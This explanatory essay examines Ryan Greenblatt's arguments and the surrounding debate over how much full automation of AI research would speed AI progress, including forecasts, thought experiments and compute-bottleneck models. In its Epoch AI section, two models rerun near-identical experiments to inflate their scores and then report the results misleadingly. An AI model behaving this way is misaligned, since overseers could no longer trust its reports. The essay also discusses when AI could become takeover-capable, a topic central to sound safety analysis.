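# Ryan Greenblatt on how much automated AI research would speed up AI progress

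## The question Greenblatt asks and the condition it rests on

Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist at Redwood Research, an organisation that works on technical AI safety and security. He asks how much faster AI progress would become once AI research and development (AI R&D) is fully automated. Full automation means that AI systems do all the research and engineering that AI companies use to improve their models, so the companies no longer need human researchers. Since early 2025, Greenblatt has argued that AI progress could then become several times faster.

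Full automation of AI research had not happened by early December 2026, so nearly all of Greenblatt's claims about the speed-up are conditional on it. Even if automated researchers would make progress five times faster, predicting progress in 2027 or 2028 also requires a forecast of when the automation arrives. Greenblatt makes such forecasts too, but he bases them on different evidence, and a reader can accept either the forecasts or the claims about the speed-up without accepting both.

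### What goes into AI progress

AI models improve because companies put in more labour, compute and data. Labour is the work of researchers and engineers. Compute is computing power, counted in H100s (a standard AI chip) or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Data is the material the models train on.

In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI spent about a quarter of its compute on serving customers, a quarter on big training runs and half on experiments. Researchers need compute for experiments that test their ideas, so labour and compute are hard to separate.

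Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach a given level of AI performance with less compute. If training a model took 3,000 H100s for a month last year and training an equally good one takes 1,000 for a month this year, algorithmic progress was threefold. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by that gain. A company that quadruples its compute and makes its methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

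Those figures are close to the real ones. In the discussion under a post he wrote with Alex Mallen, Greenblatt estimated algorithmic progress in language models at three to four times per year and hardware growth at about four times. He thought the quality-adjusted workforce was doubling each year, because headcount had roughly tripled but the average hire was getting worse.

Doubling how fast researchers think speeds up research more than doubling their number. In a project of ten experiments that each depend on the previous result, a second researcher hardly helps, while one researcher working at double speed finishes in half the time, provided the chips keep up. Extra workers are parallel labour, and faster workers (or more time) are serial labour. Greenblatt converts parallel labour to serial labour by raising the factor by which the workforce grows to the power 0.7, a parallelisation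 penalty he takes from a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Doubling the staff then counts as speeding everyone up by 2^0.7, or about 1.6 times.

The speed-up multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with automated researchers than with human ones. Even modest multipliers have large effects because the gains compound. If human researchers would make methods 3 times as efficient in a year, a multiplier of 2 would produce two years of that progress in one year, making methods 9 times as efficient. A multiplier of 5 would make them 3^5, or 243, times as efficient.

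The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a post from the start of April, Greenblatt guesses that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, and that the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data. With those shares, if a company's algorithmic progress went five times faster while its chips and data grew as before, its overall progress would go about 3.4 to 4.2 times faster.

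### A one-time speed-up, a feedback loop and an early takeover

People who say that automation would speed up AI progress may mean quite different things. The most modest is a one-time speed-up. A company replaces its human researchers with AI ones, and its algorithmic progress becomes four times faster but then stays at that pace, because each improvement in the AI researchers only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

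A stronger claim is that the speed-up would compound. Better AI would do better research, which would produce better AI, and each round of improvement would come sooner than the last even if the company added no chips. Greenblatt calls this a software-only singularity and puts the chance that it is feasible at roughly 50%.

Greenblatt and Mallen often prefer to ask about an outcome that either kind of speed-up might bring. They ask whether the leading developer could build AI powerful enough to plausibly take over without first having used AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above the existing trend. They don't count increases that come from converting factories that make other chips. At the time of their post, AI chips took up only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, so conversion could give AI developers a few more doublings of their chip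 supply without any new factories.

They draw the line at chip production because building new chip factories would slow things down. A developer whose AI was transforming the chip industry would also have shown the world what its AI could do, and it would depend on other firms and governments. In their example, OpenAI sells AI labour to ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. ASML and the Netherlands might then get a say in how AI goes, and might use it to push for measures against takeover. A developer that reaches dangerous AI on roughly the chips it can already buy faces none of these obstacles.

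A feedback loop isn't necessary for this, and it may not be sufficient. A one-time speed-up might carry AI past the threshold. So might a single large algorithmic advance or a big purchase of existing chips, even without automated research. A software-only singularity could also be too slow to matter before chip production grows. The several routes help explain why their estimate for the outcome is higher than Greenblatt's 50% for the loop. They give about a 75% chance that takeover-capable AI is feasible without the tenfold expansion, if AIs that dominate top human experts arrive before 2040. They put the chance that it would happen this way in practice at about 60%. The two figures are close because expanding chip production is slow and hard, so a developer that could do without it probably would.

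These numbers are rough, and the post acknowledges that even a threefold expansion might be enough to alert the world. The definition of "takeover-capable" is even less precise. It requires a better than 25% chance of a successful takeover, possibly with human partners, if nobody else had powerful AI. A commenter pointed out that present-day AI might already meet this definition, since any company or state with a guaranteed monopoly on future AI would have an enormous advantage. The reply conceded that the notion was "problematic" and offered another, under which AI is takeover-capable when plausible action by human institutions within a few months could no longer prevent a takeover. This is closer to what the argument needs, but the 75% figure applies to the original definition.

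Another commenter doubted the estimate. They argued that AI progress has come from scaling up hardware, algorithms and spending together, and that algorithms have always improved faster than chip production could grow, so the historical trend already includes that difference. They asked why algorithms should start improving much faster just as AI becomes dangerous. Greenblatt's answer depends on how much extra progress comes from extra research labour, which the historical data only loosely constrain.

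### When he expects full automation

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI able to at least roughly automate an AI company would exist within four years (by 2029), and a 50% chance within eight (by 2033). He specified that the capability would exist, not that anyone would have fully deployed it.

That August, after the release of GPT-5, he reviewed the year's progress in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He judged it by the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. This had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 over the longer run. He had thought there was a reasonable case that models would reach eight hours by then, but they had not. Progress was somewhat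 faster than before, without any very large jumps.

Greenblatt made the bigger revision in spring 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering), he nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. Several new models had beaten his expectations. He had also seen AIs finish software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the AI could easily test its own work and repeatedly correct it.

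A footnote specifies that the 30% is for what he calls parity, when a company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. For full automation, when firing them all would slow the work by only about 5%, he gives 26%. His median for parity was early 2031. The AIs' weak judgement kept him from forecasting faster progress. When he set his own system of AI agents on a research problem that people had already optimised heavily, it made only between a few days' and a bit over a week's worth of progress, mostly because it was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

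By August 2026, he expected full automation "perhaps somewhere around 2031, 2030", as he told Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*. His central date had moved about two or three years closer in a little over a year. Some of that shift may come from different definitions, since automating a company "roughly" is a different milestone from doing without its researchers. He also warns that his numbers change as he reflects on them; in the week before he published the spring forecast, he had drifted back towards later dates.

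### How much of the research AI does in 2026

In an April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that AI speeds up engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This is a serial speed-up, which he defines as how much faster engineers would have to work before they would give up their AI tools in exchange. Asking engineers how long their present work would take without AI gives a much larger factor, perhaps 3 to 20, because they have moved towards tasks where AI helps most, including some low-value ones.

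Greenblatt estimated the speed-up to AI progress as a whole at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The figure is low because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is one input to algorithmic progress alongside compute for experiments, and algorithmic progress is only part of overall AI progress.

Anthropic has since published a figure of its own. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It is also a share of work, which is easy to mistake for a gain in speed. If that 26% took no time at all and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go about 1.35 times faster. (AI helps with the rest too, so the true gain could be larger.)

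A test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, shows what the models still lacked. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to carry out a complete research project, inventing a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The goal was to beat a recent method, developed by humans, that trains a model on feedback from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen this method.

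Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance raise their scores, and then reported the results misleadingly. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, two newer models whose training data probably included the human paper, still fell short of its result. One task is weak evidence about AI research as a whole, but this failure is the kind Greenblatt described in the spring, and it extends to carrying out a known idea.

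Even so, AI can speed up research that people still direct. Greenblatt thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, where very fast engineers with mediocre taste would help a lot. In November 2026 METR published evidence that the effect was already large. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

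On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. How far off he was depends on which of METR's estimates one uses. They range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI's share were still 80% at 1.4, its contribution would be about 1.3, the top of his range. Outsiders cannot easily determine how far off he was, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

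Some forecasters revised their dates immediately. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They assume nobody deliberately slows development much. Greenblatt gave his date of 2030 or 2031 in August, three months before METR published.

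## The argument from slow and fast companies

Nobody has run a fully automated AI company, so nobody can measure how fast one would go. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), approach the question from the other end. They ask how much progress an AI company would make if its researchers were much slower, fewer and less talented than they are now. Most people who follow AI have some feel for that, and Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, argues that their answer commits them to a view about automation. (An intuition pump is a thought experiment that draws out a judgement of this kind.)

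### Three companies with the same compute

Each of the three imaginary companies gets 10 million H100-years of compute, where an H100-year is one H100 chip running for a year. They differ in who uses the chips and for how long.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
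| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. It has a core of about 300 experienced people and has hired aggressively for a few years. It might employ a fifth of the thousand best people in the field, but most of its staff are more like typical tech employees. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and nobody above the median. (It has nobody below the median either, but Greenblatt thinks that losing the best people matters more.)

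AutomatedCorp represents a company running 200,000 copies of an AI that matches the best human researchers. Each copy works 50 times as fast as a person, so the company fits 50 years of work into one calendar year. Greenblatt took these figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland co-wrote, and says his own estimates are similar. The factor of 50 includes a factor of 3 from working around the clock and some gain from better coordination, so raw thinking speed contributes a factor of 17 at most.

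Greenblatt assumes that running these researchers takes a fifth of the company's compute, or about ten H100s for each copy at full speed. That leaves AutomatedCorp with a little less compute for experiments than NormalCorp, whose researchers don't run on chips. But each experiment would need much less compute than it did in 2025, because algorithms would have improved since then. Greenblatt suggests that 100 H100s might train a model of roughly GPT-4's ability in a week. At that rate, 10 million H100-years would be enough to train about five million such models.

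The AutomatedCorp scenario is set slightly after AIs first become able to replace human researchers. Those first AIs might use so much compute that a company could run only a smaller number of slower ones, but Greenblatt expects their number and speed to rise quickly afterwards.

### The argument, forwards and backwards

The argument has three steps:

1. SlowCorp would make algorithmic progress at least about 10 times more slowly than NormalCorp. NormalCorp would need only about five weeks of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved.
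2. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp resembles the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should raise the pace by at least a similar factor.
3. AutomatedCorp would therefore make algorithmic progress at least about 10 times faster than NormalCorp.

Greenblatt's best guess for the last figure is 20. He gives no calculation for it, though he points out that the upper step's staff multiplier is ten times the lower step's.

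Greenblatt's first step already allows abundant compute to make up for a lot of missing labour. SlowCorp has 50 times less serial time, and its smaller staff reduces its labour by another factor of about 3 at the usual parallelisation penalty. That is about 150 times less labour in total, before any loss of talent, but he predicts only a tenfold loss of progress.

Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, because progress depends mostly on chips, should expect little from automation. Greenblatt says so, and the argument gives that person no reason to change their mind. It challenges people who believe both that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp and that AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster. They need to explain why having less labour would slow progress so much when having more would speed it up so little. Most of the discussion has been about whether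 there is such an explanation.

### Reasons why the two steps might differ

Greenblatt starts by assuming there is nothing special about the amount of research labour companies have today. If so, multiplying that labour by some factor should speed up AI progress about as much as dividing it by the same factor would slow it down. He then discusses several ways this could fail.

Crowding may make the parallelisation penalty harsher as a company grows, so going from 4,000 to 200,000 people should bring less benefit per doubling than going from 800 to 4,000. Greenblatt corrects for this by making the upper increase fiftyfold and the lower one only fivefold. The two increases have the same effect if the parallelisation exponent is 0.7 for the lower step and 0.3 for the upper, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both about 3. Had he kept 0.7 throughout, AutomatedCorp's extra staff would have had about a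 fifteenfold effect instead of a threefold one, so the correction lowers the estimate by a factor of about five.

In the forum discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a commenter accepted the model but still thought the result too high, finding a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. The commenter argued that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of managing them might grow faster than their number. Greenblatt replied that even with an exponent of 0.4, about the lowest he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to a fivefold gain in speed. He added that the AIs would also be running 50 times faster, which matters much more.

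That reply is valid but incomplete. The factor of 50 would remain even if the extra copies added nothing, but Greenblatt believes the 0.4 comes from studies of software engineering, and human engineers differ from one another more than copies of one model do. He assumes that the AIs in his scenario have already overcome any lack of diversity.

Another commenter wanted to replace the "warring intuitions" with simple models of how discoveries depend on one another, to estimate how much of the work can be done in parallel. Greenblatt doubted that such models would add much to a study of how parallel AI research already is and what economists usually find.

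SlowCorp's single week also complicates the comparison, because people lose time getting started and switching between tasks, so a year's work may be worth more than 50 times a week's. Greenblatt suggests ignoring these costs, or giving SlowCorp two weeks with the same total compute. He adds that 50 continuous years may be worth more than 50 times one year for similar reasons, but concedes that the problem is worse for the week. Some of a reader's pessimism about SlowCorp therefore comes from how short a week is, and that part shouldn't be applied to AutomatedCorp.

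The two steps also change staff quality in different ways. SlowCorp loses its best researchers, though its median researcher is as good as before. AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of the best researchers without making the best any better. If a few outstanding researchers make most of the progress, SlowCorp loses more than AutomatedCorp gains.

In a fairer version that Greenblatt describes, every SlowCorp researcher would get worse by the gap between the median researcher and the best few, and every AutomatedCorp researcher would get better by the same gap, making the top ones far better than any human. He didn't use this version because readers have no intuition for researchers outside the human range, and because he expects early automation to look more like a crowd of top human researchers than a few superhuman ones. The difference in researcher quality therefore still makes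 the version he used less symmetric.

The last difference is in the balance between labour and compute. A sensible company spends on each until another dollar on chips brings as much as another dollar on salaries. SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp are both far from that balance, and moving far from it in either direction may hurt. Greenblatt gives the example of growing wheat on a fixed amount of land, where 100 times less water would reduce the yield a lot but 100 times more wouldn't help much.

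He doubts that AI research works this way. The compute available for it grew by more than seven orders of magnitude between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2025. If research went well only within a narrow range of inputs, the field would have left that range long ago. He also points out that companies can't really pay more to get faster or much better employees. They balance their spending against the labour on the market, so their spending is weak evidence of what they could do with labour they can't hire at any salary.

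The history is less reassuring than Greenblatt suggests. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times less compute per researcher than NormalCorp, while SlowCorp has only 250 times more, so going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp changes compute per researcher by a factor ten times larger than going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Researchers in 2012 made progress with very little compute each, but they were improving small models, and Davidson objected that the scarce input is experiments near the scale of the largest current ones.

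### The slow aliens

Greenblatt's most general defence of the symmetry is a second thought experiment, about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones, but who have about as much compute as we do. For them, automating AI research would be much like our step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. One of these aliens might argue that automation would hardly help, because complex fields always show diminishing returns. If SlowCorp really is ten times slower than NormalCorp, that alien is badly wrong. Humans who use the same argument can't rule out that they are making the same mistake, so Greenblatt thinks they should give about the same answer for automation as for the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

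To get around this, a sceptic needs evidence about where human researchers stand in absolute terms. General patterns from other fields aren't enough, because the aliens could cite them too. The evidence would have to come from a detailed understanding of how research turns into progress, or from experiments that vary the amount of labour and measure the effect. Greenblatt thinks experiments could work, but he doesn't know how anyone could reliably reach that understanding. A sceptic might believe, for instance, that AI companies already use their chips about as well as possible, so faster researchers would have little left to improve. But that sceptic must also believe that researchers in the slower world would have seen signs that their own companies weren't using their chips that well.

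The argument assumes that we don't know our position and should therefore treat the possible positions alike. Even if both assumptions are right, it doesn't show that the step up and the step down are exactly equal. If each increase in labour brings a little less than the one before, the step up will be somewhat smaller than the step down for both humans and aliens. A very large difference is harder to defend, because returns would have to collapse at one particular point, just above the human level. Greenblatt accepts that there is a limit, since with enough thought a company would already know the best experiments to run, and further thinking would add nothing. But he sees no particular reason to think that we are close to it.

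Jonathan Mann, a reader of the AI Futures blog, which published the piece, granted the symmetry argument some merit but still leaned towards significant diminishing returns. He wrote that discovery often depends on conceptual breakthroughs that people can't easily divide among themselves, and that slower periods of consolidation follow the fast ones. Nobody replied to him on the blog. His point about dividing the work is a stronger objection to AutomatedCorp's 200,000 researchers than to its 50 years, and the aliens could also have noticed the pattern he describes.

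### A company in the wrong world

Greenblatt also didn't answer what may be the most damaging comment on *Slow corporations*. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for every researcher, and the commenter asked what anyone would do with them. SlowCorp couldn't put them to the obvious use, a much bigger training run, because it has no more total compute than NormalCorp. It couldn't even complete an ordinary large run, because those take longer than a week.

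The commenter argued that today's methods suit today's ratio of labour to compute. Compute grew by seven orders of magnitude, but gradually, and researchers adapted along the way. If researchers had always been scarce and chips plentiful, large training runs might finish in a day, and companies would have automated much more of the routine tuning that people now do by hand. Companies might also have started a year or two earlier on improving answers by letting models compute for longer.

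SlowCorp therefore has two handicaps. It lacks labour, and it has to use methods that don't suit it. AutomatedCorp has a matching advantage in labour but not in methods. Unsuitable methods might slow AutomatedCorp down too, although it has plenty of researcher time to develop better ones. A fair comparison would need a SlowCorp from a world that had always been short of labour. The commenter agreed that such a company would be slower than today's companies but couldn't say by how much: "who even knows what that world looks like".

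This objection points to a mismatch between the two halves of Greenblatt's case. The slow aliens have always been slow, so their methods suit their circumstances, but the SlowCorp that strikes readers as ten times slower is new to our world and uses our methods. Readers' intuitions therefore support the tenfold figure for a badly adapted company, while the alien example supports symmetry for a well adapted one. If a well adapted SlowCorp were only four times slower, the same reasoning would imply at least a fourfold speed-up for AutomatedCorp, which is large but well short of 20.

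Another commenter objected that the same total compute could come from 200,000 chips running for 50 years, with SlowCorp's staff working only 200 hours, spread evenly over that time. The commenter thought this version of SlowCorp would get much more done, because ten times as many chips generally can't make a training run ten times faster. The chips spend too much time waiting for data.

Greenblatt had already told readers to ignore such effects, including the ones that favour AutomatedCorp. Taken literally, AutomatedCorp's 50 years would allow a five-year training run on 50,000 H100s, but a real company would have to finish that run in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million. He now suggested picturing SlowCorp with 10 million magical chips that each run 50 times faster. The commenter replied that SlowCorp would then also need faster networks, faster deliveries of parts and permission to collect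 data from websites 50 times faster. Greenblatt thought such things matter little to a year of AI progress, though he was less sure about collecting data. The commenter agreed that readers should set all this aside but couldn't do it, which weakens an argument whose only evidence is the reader's intuition.

### What the extra thinking would buy

A commenter asked how a large population of AI researchers would explore unfamiliar directions and notice what their shared way of thinking leaves out. Greenblatt answered that human researchers face the same difficulty. He saw no reason it should slow the AIs more if they match the best humans, and he thought they might cope better because they could coordinate well and run experiments on their own methods.

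He did concede that full automation might arrive with AIs that are less flexible than top researchers and worse at noticing patterns, but that make up for it with speed and breadth of knowledge. Such AIs could replace a company's staff without matching the quality assumed for AutomatedCorp. The weak judgement of his own AI agents in spring 2026 makes this look like a real possibility. The commenter then asked how much speeding up everything else would help if questioning the frame of a problem is already the bottleneck, and got no reply.

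Another commenter, who also got no reply, preferred to leave out the imaginary companies and describe automation as having more people who can think for longer between experiments. In those terms, AutomatedCorp runs about as many experiments as NormalCorp but puts 2,500 times as much researcher time into each. The commenter tentatively expected longer thinking to have steeply diminishing returns. Adding more thinkers might not help much either, because researchers learn which experiments are worth running mostly by running experiments, and AutomatedCorp has no more compute than NormalCorp.

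## Whether a shortage of compute would cancel the gain

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a new training method works. That takes chips, and AutomatedCorp has no more chips than NormalCorp. Sceptics accept that better researchers would waste less compute, but they argue that once every experiment is about as well designed as it can be, extra researchers have nothing left to improve. They also argue that progress would then slow, because as ideas get harder to find, each advance would take more experiments than the last, with the same number of chips to run them on.

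Davidson sets out the objection this way in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), then argues against it. He considers it the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, which Greenblatt calls a software-only singularity.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists often use the CES production function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution") to describe how two inputs combine. Davidson applies it to AI research:

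Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is compute, L is labour, and α is the weight on compute, which Davidson sets at 0.5. The substitution parameter, ρ, determines how far labour can replace compute. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = K^α · L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb-Douglas. A hundred times more labour then makes progress ten times faster, and ten thousand times more makes it a hundred times faster, without limit.

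If ρ is below 0 and K stays at 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y can never exceed α^(1/ρ), however many researchers there are and however clever or fast they are. This ceiling is 32 times the present pace at ρ = −0.2, about 6 times at −0.4, and twice at −1.

Davidson was answering Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which uses an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval of how easily US factories replace capital with labour. Their result corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch argued that if AI research is similar, the feedback loop would die out before software became even ten times more efficient. Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from. The ceiling of six times the present pace is his own reconstruction of the argument.

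Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but it offered two other pieces of evidence. Of the software fields it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold per year. And scientists have already automated much of their programming and laboratory work without an explosion of progress. The second point is weak evidence about full automation, because people still did the rest of the work in all those cases and could slow progress.

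### The slow and fast companies in numbers

The formula can explain why losing labour would slow progress so much and gaining it would help so little, which is what Greenblatt challenged sceptics to do with his thought experiment. Suppose, for example, that α is 0.5 and NormalCorp has one unit of compute and one of labour. SlowCorp then has 154 times less labour (50 × 5^0.7) and AutomatedCorp has 162 times more (50 × 50^0.3), ignoring differences in researcher quality.

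| ρ | Ceiling on the pace | SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 12 times slower | 13 times faster |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 23 times slower | 7 times faster |
| −0.4 | About 6 times | 37 times slower | 4 times faster |

At ρ = 0 the two steps are almost the same size, as Greenblatt's argument requires. At −0.4 someone can consistently believe that SlowCorp would make almost no progress and that AutomatedCorp would be only four times faster. The asymmetry damages the argument even more if SlowCorp is only ten times slower, as Greenblatt guesses. Setting α to give that slowdown makes AutomatedCorp about 10 times faster at ρ = 0, but only 3.4 times faster at −0.2 and 1.8 times at −0.4.

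The table also assumes that NormalCorp is at the balance point between labour and compute, which Greenblatt disputes. If labour is much scarcer than compute at today's companies, the two steps become more alike. With a weight of 0.9 on labour and ρ at −0.2, SlowCorp would be 111 times slower and AutomatedCorp 72 times faster. But that slowdown is much larger than Greenblatt's original intuition suggested. The formula makes SlowCorp about ten times slower and AutomatedCorp at least ten times faster only if ρ is close to 0.

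Greenblatt's evidence for such a value is that compute has grown by seven orders of magnitude since 2012. If ρ were well below 0, one of the two inputs should have become a hard bottleneck during that growth. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula, and it moved him further towards values above −0.2.

### Why AI research might differ from a factory

Davidson already had several reasons for doubting the manufacturing figure. One was that economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. AutomatedCorp changes that ratio by a factor of more than a hundred, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

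Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Over the long run, economies behave more as if ρ were 0. Davidson cites a possible explanation from the economist Chad Jones, which is that people eventually invent ways of working that suit the new mix of inputs. Factories may take decades to do this, but AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson describes an extreme toy example and tentatively credits it to Greenblatt. With infinitely many AI researchers, some could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so run experiments without any experimental compute. Labour could then replace compute completely, so a formula with a fixed ceiling must be wrong somewhere. As Davidson notes, the example has no practical use. AI researchers run on chips themselves, and doing the arithmetic in their heads would take far more computing than running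 the experiment.

The manufacturing data also cover only changes in the number of workers, but much of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed and talent. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times.

Davidson's most direct argument is that the ceilings are implausibly low. He asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today. They could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, optimise every piece of software and think of much better ideas. He finds a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and one below 30 doubtful, which would rule out most values of ρ from other industries. However, this is an intuition about an extreme case, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low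 maximum.

He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That may be true for his question, which was whether a feedback loop could start. The exact value matters more for Greenblatt's estimate, because moving ρ from 0 to −0.2 cuts AutomatedCorp's gain in the example from 13 to 7.

### Experiments near the size of the largest runs

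More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips. If the scarce input is experiments rather than compute itself, automated researchers would therefore increase its supply by improving algorithms. A sceptic can reply that small experiments teach little, and that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't increase that number if the company keeps making its largest runs as big as it can.

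Davidson rejected this reply in his April 2025 note. He argued that the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress hadn't slowed. A commenter pointed out that the number a single company could run might not have fallen. A company that spends 100 times more on its largest model can also spend 100 times more on experiments, and so run as many as before at a thousandth of the model's size. Davidson thought that companies' largest runs had also grown faster than their own compute, but he wasn't confident.

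He took the sceptic's version more seriously in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, where he told Greenblatt that growth in compute did not answer it. Elsewhere he estimated that research labour had grown perhaps a hundredfold in a decade, but only about tenfold after adjusting for crowding and falling quality. If the number of near-frontier experiments stayed roughly constant, the ratio of adjusted labour to experiments had risen tenfold, not by a factor of millions. Even a ρ of −0.4 would fit that history.

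Greenblatt, who said he didn't yet understand the view well, found it implausible that lessons from smaller but still very large experiments would stop carrying over. He also suggested that AutomatedCorp could get around the problem by aiming for a training run of about 10^25 FLOP, perhaps a thousand times smaller than the largest it could run, and doing many experiments near that size. This would set it back by the equivalent of a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. At ten times the normal pace, it could make that up in about five months, though this assumes the disputed speed-up. Davidson agreed that the strategy was plausible.

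But he doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models, or taught models to use tools, by running endless experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Such models may be too weak to learn these skills, and then researchers would learn nothing from the experiments. Another commenter guessed that companies usually test a new method at a scale within a factor of 100 of the final run before they trust it. The reply was that if this were strictly necessary, almost nothing learned so far would matter for much more powerful AI, yet companies still use methods that are many years old.

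### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company shifts from labour to compute when labour becomes relatively more expensive. An elasticity above 1 means ρ is above 0 and there is no ceiling.

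They got two contradictory estimates of the elasticity. It was 2.58 with plain compute as the input, so labour could easily replace compute, but −0.10 with near-frontier experiments as the input. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

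The answers differ because, relative to wages, one input became cheaper and the other more expensive. The price of a unit of computing fell sharply, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if they could use it in place of people. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on this input, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

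The data can't settle which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that every company had always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, even though the model is meant to estimate the effect of that number. The more optimistic estimate also depends on how they calculated compute prices. Another method lowered the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and is inside Davidson's range. They also treated all labour as alike, so their estimates, like the manufacturing ones, can't show what faster or more talented researchers would add.

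### Whether small tests predict large gains

Another way to approach the dispute is to look at how much compute past discoveries needed. Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, that the most valuable ones needed a lot. His team at the University of Chicago divided algorithmic advances into those that help at any scale and those whose benefits appear only with large amounts of compute. They tested several advances on a language model with 165 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), about a tenth the size of the full GPT-2.

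Together, three advances that help at any scale let the small model reach the same accuracy with about 3.5 times less compute. Josephson compared this with gains of 10 to 50 times or more from compute-dependent advances such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He attributed perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to such compute-dependent advances and concluded that a software intelligence explosion would be harder than it might seem.

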